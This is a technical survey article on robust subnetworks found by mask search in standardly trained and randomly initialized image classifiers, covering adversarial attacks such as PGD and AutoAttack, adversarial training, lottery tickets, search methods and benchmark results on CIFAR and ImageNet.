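# Robust subnetworks inside standardly trained and randomly initialized neural networks

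## Adversarial perturbations, robust features and subnetworks

A robust subnetwork is a part of a neural network that still classifies inputs correctly after an attacker has altered them slightly, even though the full network fails. A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and training sets the weights. Deleting some of the weights and leaving the rest unchanged produces a subnetwork of the full network, which is called the host network. Researchers have reported robust subnetworks in image classifiers that had only ordinary training, in networks whose weights are still at their random initial values, and in language models.

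### Perturbations and how to measure resistance to them

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x, chosen from a set Δ of permitted changes, that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The permitted changes are small enough that the correct label y stays the same. For images, the most common constraint is an ℓ∞ limit, which allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255. Each pixel's red, green and blue values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8, and many papers write the limit as ε = 8. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, ε is usually 4/255. Some experiments instead limit the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

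In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted these limits for a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. They assume the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. They consider resistance to such tiny changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because many other alterations also leave an image recognisable.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it.

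Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because it counts only inputs for which a proof rules out every harmful perturbation within the limit. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Its guarantee applies to that majority answer and holds with high probability. Certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin, particularly for networks trained without regard to certification.

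The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image, or from a random point near it, and repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here θ is the weights and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, and Π then pulls the result back to within ε of the original image. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps, while an older attack, FGSM, takes one step of size ε.

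In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a reason to trust PGD, conjecturing that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss.

PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces such failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of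 its decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had vanished almost everywhere, and dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two. For 13 models, it was lower by more than 10%.

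The choice of attack matters for ordinary networks too. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced robust subnetworks of random networks, reports that a ResNet18, a common mid-sized image classifier, trained against attacks has a robust accuracy of 50.19% under PGD-20 and 46.39% under AutoAttack. Several of the paper's comparisons between subnetworks depend on differences smaller than this 3.8-point gap.

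### Adversarial training and its price

Standard training adjusts the weights to make the loss small on unmodified data. For a network trained this way, robust accuracy under PGD is close to zero. Adversarial training instead solves a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack approximates the inner maximum, and training minimizes the resulting loss over the weights. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images as ordinary training data. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with seven attack steps at ε = 8. Their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% under standard training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

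These accuracies have risen a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for the 8/255 limit, published between 2018 and 2024, with standardly trained models. The most robust of the 98 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. On average, the RobustBench models' clean accuracy is 7.6 percentage points lower than that of standardly trained models with the same or a closely related architecture. Adversarial training is also slow because every update needs its own attack. Fu and colleagues cite a slowdown of 3 to 30 times.

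Robustness also seems to need large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD attacks, the networks ended up giving the same answer to every input, although they could learn the task well from clean data. This gives reason to doubt that a subnetwork with a tenth of the weights would be robust, but the result may not apply to a small subnetwork selected from a large network, since the experiment trained small networks from the start.

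### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard training produces fragile networks because the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Their definitions assume two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one.

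A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which means that on average it agrees with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The infimum is the worst an attacker can do to the feature on that input, so a robust feature agrees with the label on average even under the worst attack. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test for some ρ clearly above zero but not the second for any γ ≥ 0.

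Ilyas and colleagues then treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, where the sign of the sum is the predicted label. Standard training uses any feature that correlates with the label, because doing so lowers the loss whether or not the feature is robust. In adversarial training, the inner maximization makes non-robust features anti-correlated with the label, so relying on them raises the loss.

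These features are functions of the input, and whether they are useful depends on the data. A dataset can contain many robust features even if a given network computes none of them, so finding robust features in CIFAR-10 reveals little about what a classifier trained on it computes.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that, under their definitions, a useful robust feature added to a useless fragile one can count as a single useful, non-robust feature. They argue that their experiments with altered training sets rule this out for the features they studied. The possibility is still relevant to subnetworks, because deleting the right weights might remove the fragile part and keep the robust part.

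### An example small enough to compute

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification task that can be worked out by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are independent normal variables with mean ηy and variance 1. In the example used here, d = 100, η = 0.2, and the attacker can move every coordinate by up to ε = 0.4.

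A single weak coordinate is almost useless for predicting the label. The sum of all 100 is normally distributed with mean 20y and standard deviation 10. Its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts each of the 100 coordinates by 0.4 against the label, the mean of the sum becomes −20y and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The first coordinate is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.4 cannot change its sign, and its accuracy is 95% with or without the attack.

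The definitions classify the coordinates accordingly. For the first coordinate, the average of y times the coordinate is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the attack lowers it to 0.5. For each weak coordinate, the average is 0.2, and the attack lowers it to −0.2. The weak coordinates don't have exactly unit variance, but this doesn't affect the signs of the averages.

Suppose the host network sums all 101 coordinates, each with weight 1, and outputs the sign of the sum. A mask that keeps only the weight on the first coordinate makes it a robust classifier.

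| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 100 weak coordinates | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Host: sum of all 101 coordinates | 98.2% | 2.6% |
| Host after masking: first coordinate only | 95% | 95% |

The mask lowers clean accuracy by about three points, and some loss is unavoidable on this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when ε is at least 2η, any classifier for this task with clean accuracy of at least 1 − a has robust accuracy of at most a · p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the first coordinate. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data would not help, because the bound follows from the data distribution.

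They also show that when the weak coordinates are somewhat stronger (η ≥ 4/√d), standard training gives a support vector machine, a classical linear classifier, above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy. Training on the adversarial loss instead gives it clean and robust accuracy of p.

How much a standardly trained network relies on the robust coordinate depends on the assumed data. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) changes the example so that the best possible classifier reaches 94.4% accuracy on clean data and a robust one reaches 88.0% with or without an attack. It concludes that training for accuracy alone does not select only non-robust features. If so, a standardly trained network would contain some robust features that a mask could isolate.

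Li and Li (2024) prove a less encouraging result in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They model an image as many patches, a few of which carry a strong robust feature while most carry a weak, non-robust one. They prove that standard training of a two-layer convolutional network on such data mainly learns the non-robust features, and report that experiments on three real image datasets, including CIFAR-10, support this result. A network with standard training may therefore contain little that is robust. However, the proof covers only the two-layer network on synthetic data, and it does not rule out that the network also learns some robust features.

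### Masks and lottery tickets

In general, a mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one for each of the N weights in θ. Multiplying the weights by the mask entry by entry gives the subnetwork m ⊙ θ. If the mask keeps k weights, the remaining ratio is k/N. A remaining ratio of 10% means a sparsity of 90%. The mask in the example kept one weight of 101. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so it has about 2 to the power of 11 million possible masks, too many to try them all. A mask search optimizes the mask on data while keeping the weights fixed. Most searches for robust subnetworks use the min-max problem above, but optimize the mask instead of the weights.

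The idea that large networks contain good subnetworks predates the work on robustness, and it has two versions that are easy to confuse. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a sparse subnetwork that matches the full network when trained alone from its initial weights. This subnetwork, called a winning ticket, may be useless until it is trained. To find one, they trained the full network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and repeated the cycle.

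A strong lottery ticket needs no weight training. The best-known demonstration is *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* by Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues (2019). According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* by Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that classified ImageNet as accurately as a trained ResNet-34. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report 88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a subnetwork that keeps 9.5% of a random Wide ResNet-50's weights.

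Those results cover only clean accuracy. Fu and colleagues ran the search on adversarial examples and used the name "robust scratch tickets" for the subnetworks they found in random networks. Subnetworks found the same way in trained networks are called robust trained tickets, which are "natural" if the full network had standard training and "adversarial" if it had adversarial training. The natural tickets are the most puzzling because they can be fairly robust even when the full network has almost no robust accuracy.

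On the selection account, this is the example on a larger scale. The host already had a robust feature, fragile ones outweighed it, and the mask removed them. On the construction account, the search builds robust features out of weights that did not compute them before. Selection is less plausible for a random host, because the weights have never been trained on data and could include a robust feature only by luck. The search, however, uses labelled data and an attack at every step, and it has an enormous number of masks to choose from.

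Accuracy alone cannot show whether masking selects a robust feature that the host already computed or creates a new one. For example, the toy host could have either of two hidden layers, both made of linear units. In the first, one unit passes on the robust coordinate and another adds up the 100 weak ones. Deleting the second unit's outgoing weight selects a feature that the first unit already computed. In the other, a single unit adds up all 101 coordinates. Deleting its 100 weights from the weak coordinates leaves it computing the robust coordinate alone, which no unit did before. The two hosts give the same answer to every input, and after masking both score 95% with and without the attack. For real networks, we therefore need to check whether the host computed the robust features before the search.

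## How a mask search finds a robust subnetwork

For a mask search, the min-max problem of adversarial training becomes:

minimize over m with at most k ones: E[ max over δ in Δ of L(m ⊙ θ, x + δ, y) ]

Gradient descent cannot optimize the mask m directly because its entries can only be 0 or 1. The search therefore gives every weight a real-valued score, and the mask keeps the weights with the highest scores. Ramanujan and colleagues devised this method, edge-popup, to find accurate subnetworks in random networks. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combined it with the adversarial loss to prune trained networks, and Fu and colleagues then used the combination on random networks.

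### One iteration of the search

Each iteration has four steps.

1. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero. Fu and colleagues use the same remaining ratio in every layer.
2. Run PGD against this masked network on a batch of training images. On CIFAR-10 they take seven attack steps.
3. Feed the perturbed images through the masked network and compute the loss from the correct labels.
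4. Compute the gradient of the loss for every score, including the scores of weights that the mask has removed, and update them all.

The next iteration builds a new mask from the new scores, so a removed weight can come back. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) point this out in their account of edge-popup in *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms*.

The fourth step cannot use the true derivative of the mask with respect to the scores. A tiny change in one score almost never changes which weights rank highest, so this derivative is zero nearly everywhere, and the scores would never move. The search therefore uses straight-through estimation. It computes the network's output with the real mask of zeros and ones, but computes gradients as if the derivative of each mask entry with respect to its score were 1.

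For a single neuron the resulting update is short. Suppose the neuron receives inputs z₁, z₂ and so on, and adds them up as I = Σ mᵢθᵢzᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient for score sᵢ is ∂L/∂I times θᵢzᵢ times the derivative of the mask entry, which now equals 1. With a learning rate η, the update is

sᵢ ← sᵢ − η · (∂L/∂I) · θᵢ · zᵢ

Adversarial training would update a weight using the gradient ∂L/∂I · zᵢ. A mask search multiplies this gradient by the weight and uses the result to update the connection's score instead. The score rises when strengthening the connection, without changing its sign, would reduce the loss.

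### A swap worked by hand

Suppose a neuron has four weights, A to D, and the mask keeps two of them. The correct label is y = +1, and the neuron predicts the sign of I. For easy arithmetic, the loss is max(0, 1 − yI), so ∂L/∂I = −1 whenever I is below 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.2. Each update then adds 0.2 · θᵢ · zᵢ to weight i's score, where zᵢ is the input after the attack.

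| Weight | Value | Clean input | Attacked input | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.26 | **0.46** |
| B | +1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | **0.50** | **0.48** |
| C | +1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | **0.45** | 0.41 |
| D | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The mask keeps the weights whose scores are in bold, which at first are B and C. On the clean input, the neuron computes 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct. The attack lowers both inputs by 0.4, so the sum becomes −0.3 and the answer is wrong. The attack doesn't change the inputs to A and D because the mask has cut them off, so changing them would not affect the loss.

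The update lowers the scores of B and C, whose inputs now have the wrong sign. It also lowers D's score, because D's input would be useful but its weight has the wrong sign. A's score rises past C's, and A takes C's place. When the attacker tries again, the inputs to A and B fall to 0.6 and −0.1, and their sum of 0.5 is still correct.

On the clean input, the same step would have left B and C in the mask, with scores of 0.56 and 0.49 against 0.46 for A. A second clean step would have added A, because A's input is the most informative even without an attack. In this case, the adversarial examples only make the swap happen sooner.

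Such swaps should help. A weight that overtakes another in a single step must have had the larger update, so exchanging the two lowers the loss on those inputs, at least to a first approximation. The approximation can fail when many weights are swapped at once. It also leaves out the attacker's response. A's score rose because of an unattacked input of 1.0, but once A was in the mask, the attack cut that input to 0.6. In a deep network, most inputs also reach the output through other connections, so the attack will rarely leave one unchanged. Still, the search is not guaranteed to end at the best mask.

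### Choosing the starting scores

The search has to start from some set of scores, and in trained hosts the choice makes a large difference. Sehwag and colleagues set each starting score in proportion to the weight:

sᵢ = √(6 / fan-in) · θᵢ / max|θ|

The maximum is over all the weights in the layer, and the fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit. For a 3×3 filter over 64 channels, the fan-in is 576 and the square root is about 0.10. HYDRA ranks scores by their absolute value, so the first mask keeps the largest weights, as ordinary magnitude pruning does. The search then improves on this mask, and by the end it has removed some large weights and kept smaller ones instead.

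They compared this scaled initialization with random starting scores on a VGG16, an older image classifier with about 15 million weights. The full network was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and had a robust accuracy of 51.9%. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 after another round of adversarial training on the remaining weights.

| How the subnetwork was chosen | 10% of weights remain | 5% remain | 1% remain |
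|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search, scaled starting scores | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |
| Mask search, random starting scores (four kinds) | 44.8–45.2% | 42.1–42.5% | 36.4–36.8% |
| Largest weights, no search | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 45.6% | 42.3% | 24.6% |

With 10% or 5% of the weights left, a search from random scores did worse than magnitude pruning without a search. It did better only at 1%. This is probably because random scores keep a small random subset of the trained weights, which destroys most of what the host had learned, and the search had only 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to recover. The paper's own initialization reportedly gives larger gradients throughout the search and makes it converge faster. Because of the extra training at the end, the table measures how good a starting point each mask provides, not how robust the subnetwork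 was with its original weights.

The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Removing the square-root factor lowered robust accuracy from 35.8% to 31.6% at a remaining ratio of 1%, measured before any further training. Multiplying all the scores in a layer by a constant changes neither their ranking nor their gradients. Under plain gradient descent, dividing the scores by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten, so the factor controls how easily weights enter or leave the subnetwork.

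Scaled initialization wouldn't help with most of the random hosts that Fu and colleagues used. In those hosts, all the weights in a layer have the same absolute value and differ only in sign, so starting scores proportional to the weights would all tie.

### Only the weights are untrained

Robust scratch tickets are untrained only in their weights, although the paper's title refers to "inborn robustness" and its abstract emphasizes that the subnetworks involve no model training. The search optimizes one real number per weight, just as training does. On CIFAR-10 it goes through the 50,000 labelled training images 160 times and attacks every image on every pass. Fu and colleagues attribute the robustness to the search, which they say finds the weight locations that matter for robustness. They suggest that choosing locations in a random network may work as well as adversarially training the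 weight values.

The search also needs a lot of data. Sehwag and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained VGG16 to 1% of its weights and varied the number of images available to the search. A few images gave little improvement over magnitude pruning. The improvement became substantial at about 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and grew as they added more. A small sample might have been enough if the mask only had to pick out a few robust features that were plainly visible in the host. But this host was already robust and they measured accuracy after further training, so the experiment is weak evidence about hosts with standard training.

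We can also calculate how much a mask could store. The number of ways to keep k of N weights is the binomial coefficient N over k, and for large N its base-2 logarithm is close to N · H(p), where p is the remaining ratio and

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a remaining ratio of 20%, H is 0.72 bits per weight. The ResNet18 in these experiments has 11.17 million weights, so its mask can hold about 8 million bits, or one megabyte. A label for one of ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so all the labels in the CIFAR-10 training set together carry at most about 166,000 bits.

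| Remaining ratio | Bits per weight | Capacity of a ResNet18 mask | Multiple of the CIFAR-10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 11.2 million bits | 67 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 8.1 million bits | 49 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 5.2 million bits | 32 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.2 million bits | 19 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.9 million bits | 5 |

Even a mask that keeps one weight in a hundred can store five times as much information as the training labels contain. The two amounts would be equal at a remaining ratio of about 0.14%, or some 15,000 weights. This makes the construction account possible, because a mask has ample capacity to encode features that the host never computed.

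A mask's capacity is only an upper limit on how much information the search took from the data. If many different masks are robust, specifying one of them takes far fewer bits than the mask can hold. For instance, if one mask in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ were robust, 1,000 bits would be enough.

A computer can regenerate a random host from the seed of its random number generator, so everything the subnetwork has learned about images must be in its mask. But a trained host's weights already contain information from the training images, and the mask adds to it.

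### Batch normalization

A search may change a network's batch normalization as well as its mask. Batch normalization, used in networks such as ResNet18, rescales the signals in each channel using their mean and variance. During training, the network computes these from the current batch and keeps running averages of them to use on test images. Most versions also have a learned scale and shift for each channel.

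The running averages normally change whenever the network processes a batch in training mode, even if every weight is frozen. A mask search probably needs these updates, because removing 80% or 90% of the weights changes the size of the signals, and the host's old averages would no longer match them. Updating the averages requires images but no labels. Learning the scales and shifts would matter more, because it would train part of the network on the adversarial loss. The scales and shifts are only about a tenth of one percent of a ResNet18's parameters, but each acts on a whole channel.

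Fu and colleagues do not mention batch normalization, so we cannot tell from their claim that no weight changed whether the normalization scales, shifts and averages stayed fixed. To attribute the robustness to the mask alone, one would have to freeze the scales and shifts and report how the averages were computed.

### What a search costs

An iteration of mask search takes about as much computation as an iteration of adversarial training. With seven attack steps, each iteration runs seven forward and backward passes to perturb the images and one more to update the scores, compared with one in standard training. The sparsity of the mask reduces this computation little, because score gradients must also be computed for the removed weights.

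For a random host, the search replaces adversarial training and takes roughly as much compute. Fu and colleagues ran 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, which took about 250,000 forward and backward passes on batches of 256 images. They also searched with FGSM, a single-step attack that takes less compute, and still found robust subnetworks, but PGD-7 gave better ones at every remaining ratio they compared. On ImageNet they searched for 100 epochs using a one-step attack with a random start.

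A search can be much shorter when the host is already trained. Sehwag and colleagues generally trained hosts for 100 epochs and searched for 20, with ten attack steps per batch, and they report large gains after as few as five epochs of search. On that schedule, standard training followed by a mask search takes as much computation as 100 + 20 × 11 = 320 epochs of standard training, while adversarial training for 100 epochs takes as much as 1,100. Finding a robust subnetwork in a standardly trained host can therefore take less computation than adversarial training, which is useful if the subnetwork is accurate enough.

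### Newer search methods

Edge-popup has a weakness in its sharp cutoff. Two weights with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of it, and a small change in the scores can then alter the mask and the loss. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to make the search less sensitive to this. They minimize the loss at the worst nearby set of scores:

minimize over s: max over z of the adversarial loss with mask M(s + z, k)

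Here M(s + z, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest entries of s + z. In each layer, the norm of z is at most γ times the norm of the score vector s, with γ = 0.001 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. After perturbing the images, the search takes one step in z to raise the loss. It computes the score gradient at s + z, updates the scores, and then removes z. The score perturbation begins after five ordinary epochs and usually makes the mask drift less from its first version.

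Piras and colleagues tested robustness directly, with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 hosts, their addition raised the robust accuracy of HYDRA's ResNet18 subnetworks by 0.1 to 1.6 points before any further training of the weights. Results varied by about that much between runs. The gains were larger for VGG16, where robust accuracy rose from 20.5% to 29.7% when 1% of the weights remained. In random hosts, the addition improved 9 of 12 results on CIFAR-10, mostly by less than a point. These searches lasted 20 epochs and reached at most about 35% robust accuracy.

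So the flatter loss helps most where the original search does badly, and it does little to explain why robust subnetworks exist. It also makes the search slower. On one graphics card, a 20-epoch search in a ResNet18 took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27, an increase of 21%. The paper lists the increase as 17% because it divides the difference by the longer time.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum do away with straight-through estimation. In their 2026 method each weight has a gate

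z = max(0, min(1, μ + noise))

where μ is a number to be learned and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gate can take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, so its gradient with respect to μ exists without a substitute. Fresh noise at each step lets a closed gate reopen. There is no fixed k. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates, and the strength of the penalty determines how sparse the result is. When the search ends, the method drops the noise and keeps the weights with μ above zero.

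The paper's sparse subnetwork of a randomly initialized Wide ResNet-50 is as accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images as one that edge-popup found with 50% of the weights. The paper does not test its subnetworks against adversarial attacks. It uses "robustness" to mean that the search still works when the host network is smaller. The same gates could be trained on adversarial examples, but a mask that is more accurate on clean images is not necessarily more accurate under attack.

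Genetic algorithms use no gradients. Altmann and colleagues start with 100 random masks for a random network and measure the accuracy of each. They combine pairs of masks, flip single entries at random, add some new masks, and carry the 100 most accurate into the next generation, breaking ties in favor of sparser masks. The method separated two classes of points in the plane well, but its mean accuracy on small images of handwritten digits was only about 54% with ten classes.

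Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms*, address the difficulty with many classes by selecting masks for low loss instead of high accuracy. They also remove any remaining weight whose removal doesn't reduce accuracy. Both versions select for performance on clean data and for sparsity. A search for robust masks would have to run an attack on every candidate separately, which would multiply the computation.

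Experiments with genetic algorithms suggest that a host may still contain a robust subnetwork when edge-popup fails to find one. On a task with two noisy rings of points, Altmann and colleagues found that edge-popup never got above 50% accuracy, the level of guessing, in hosts with either of two standard kinds of random weights. It did much better when they drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, but the genetic algorithm still found more accurate subnetworks in hosts of that kind, with a mean accuracy of up to 91.6%.

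## Robust subnetworks in randomly initialized image classifiers

Fu and colleagues searched for robust scratch tickets in randomly initialized networks. They used a ResNet18 and a larger WideResNet32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet50 and a ResNet101 on ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For comparison, they adversarially trained dense networks in the usual way.

Fu and colleagues' main test was PGD-20, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR, and they averaged the results over three random seeds.

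### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Before the search, a random host does little better than chance, which is about 10% accuracy on ten classes. A robust scratch ticket with 20% of ResNet18's weights came within 2.08 points of the adversarially trained ResNet18 in robust accuracy and 2.43 points in clean accuracy.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Weights kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
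|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 100% | 81.73% | 50.19% |
| ResNet18, ticket | 20% | 79.30% | 48.11% |
| WideResNet32, adversarially trained | 100% | 85.93% | 52.27% |
| WideResNet32, ticket | 10% | 83.45% | 51.39% |

The WideResNet32 ticket is about one percentage point more robust than the trained ResNet18, although it has 60% fewer weights. It also slightly beats an earlier method that finds lottery tickets and then trains them. That method reached 50.48% with 20% of a WideResNet32's weights.

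Fu and colleagues call the tickets comparable to the trained networks at remaining ratios from 5% to 40%, but the tickets' clean accuracy is usually noticeably lower. In *Supplementary Materials of Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues report the clean accuracy of a defence that picks one of several tickets at random for each image, which is effectively the average over those tickets. For tickets with 7% to 30% of the weights, this average on CIFAR-100 is 52.88% in ResNet18 and 54.89% in WideResNet32, compared with 56.88% and 61.14% for the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the average loss is about 3.6 points for both architectures, so the 20% ticket in the table is better than most.

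A second group obtained similar results on CIFAR-10. In *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of search in four host networks at ten remaining ratios between 7% and 70%. Their ResNet18 tickets had clean accuracies of 76.8% to 79.8%, and their robust accuracies under PGD-20 ranged only from 45.1% to 47.3%. The most robust of these was slightly less robust than Fu and colleagues' 20% ticket. Average robust accuracy rose with the size of the host, from 46.3% for ResNet18 to 49.7% for WideResNet38.

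One random host can also classify animals and vehicles with one mask and digits with another. Fu and colleagues searched a ResNet18 with the same random weights for tickets on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. These tickets were up to 2.75 points more robust than tickets from a host adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The random host seems unlikely to have already computed robust features for both tasks, although simple features such as edge detectors could be useful for either.

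### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues compared tickets with an adversarially trained ResNet18 that has about as many weights.

| Network | Weights kept | Number of weights | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 100% | 11.17 million | 2/255 | 56.25% | 37.09% |
| ResNet50, ticket | 40% | 9.41 million | 2/255 | 53.84% | 35.24% |
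| ResNet101, ticket | 25% | 10.62 million | 2/255 | 60.56% | 40.65% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 100% | 11.17 million | 4/255 | 50.41% | 25.46% |
| ResNet50, ticket | 40% | 9.41 million | 4/255 | 46.36% | 21.99% |
| ResNet101, ticket | 25% | 10.62 million | 4/255 | 54.84% | 26.68% |

The ResNet101 tickets beat the trained network at both limits, but their lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 3.56 points to 1.22 at ε = 4/255. The ResNet50 tickets do worse than the trained network on every measure.

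Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two hosts to ResNet101's larger number of weights. That may be right, but a ResNet101 ticket also has many more layers than a ResNet18, and the extra depth could help whether or not the weights are trained. It would be fairer to compare the ticket with an adversarially trained ResNet101 that has three quarters of its weights removed. Finding the small ticket also requires a search over all 42.5 million weights of the host.

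### Too many weights or too few

Tickets get worse when they keep very many or very few of the network's weights. Fu and colleagues explain that a ticket with more than about 60% of the weights is too similar to the random network it comes from, while a very sparse one has too few weights for the task.

The signs of the weights may explain the failure at high remaining ratios. Suppose that half of a neuron's random weights have a sign that helps and half have one that hurts. A mask that keeps 50% of the weights can drop all the harmful ones. If it has to keep 70%, at least two in seven of the weights it keeps are harmful, and at 90% at least four in nine are. The search has more freedom in a deep network, because which sign helps depends on the other weights. A shortage of possible masks cannot explain the failure, because there are exactly as many masks that keep 90% of the weights as masks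 that keep 10%.

On an easy task, removing a few weights from a random network may be enough for high clean accuracy. *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks with randomly initialized, fixed weights* (2020) reports a search that removed less than 8% of the weights from a small random network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The search used no attacks, and the subnetwork reached 96.8% clean accuracy, compared with 97.9% for the same network after ordinary training.

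At high sparsity, part of the problem is how the mask divides the remaining weights among the layers. The first layer of the usual CIFAR-10 ResNet has 64 filters with 27 weights each, or 1,728 weights in all. If every layer keeps 1% of its weights, this layer keeps 17, so at least 47 of its filters are empty.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Binary Models by Pruning Randomly-initialized Networks*, vary this division. If layer i has nᵢ weights and keeps mᵢ of them, their rule is that

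mᵢ / nᵢᵖ is the same in every layer

With p = 1, all layers keep the same share of their weights, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments. With p = 0, all layers keep the same number of weights, except that layers with fewer than that number keep them all. With values in between, smaller layers keep a larger share of their weights than larger layers do, but the difference is smaller than at p = 0. The table shows the robust accuracy of tickets in a randomly initialized ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

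| Weights kept | Same share in every layer (p = 1) | Small layers favoured (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.85% | 4.35% |
| 20% | 43.23% | 15.03% |
| 10% | 42.13% | 28.12% |
| 5% | 41.12% | 42.65% |
| 1% | 34.57% | 44.88% |
| 0.5% | 26.67% | 40.97% |
| 0.2% | 20.56% | 33.09% |

At a remaining ratio of 1%, the better division adds ten points and gives the best result in the table, so about 200,000 weights of a random ResNet34 are enough if they are in the right layers. At 50%, the same division fails badly because the small layers keep all or nearly all of their random weights, which leaves the mask almost no control over what they compute.

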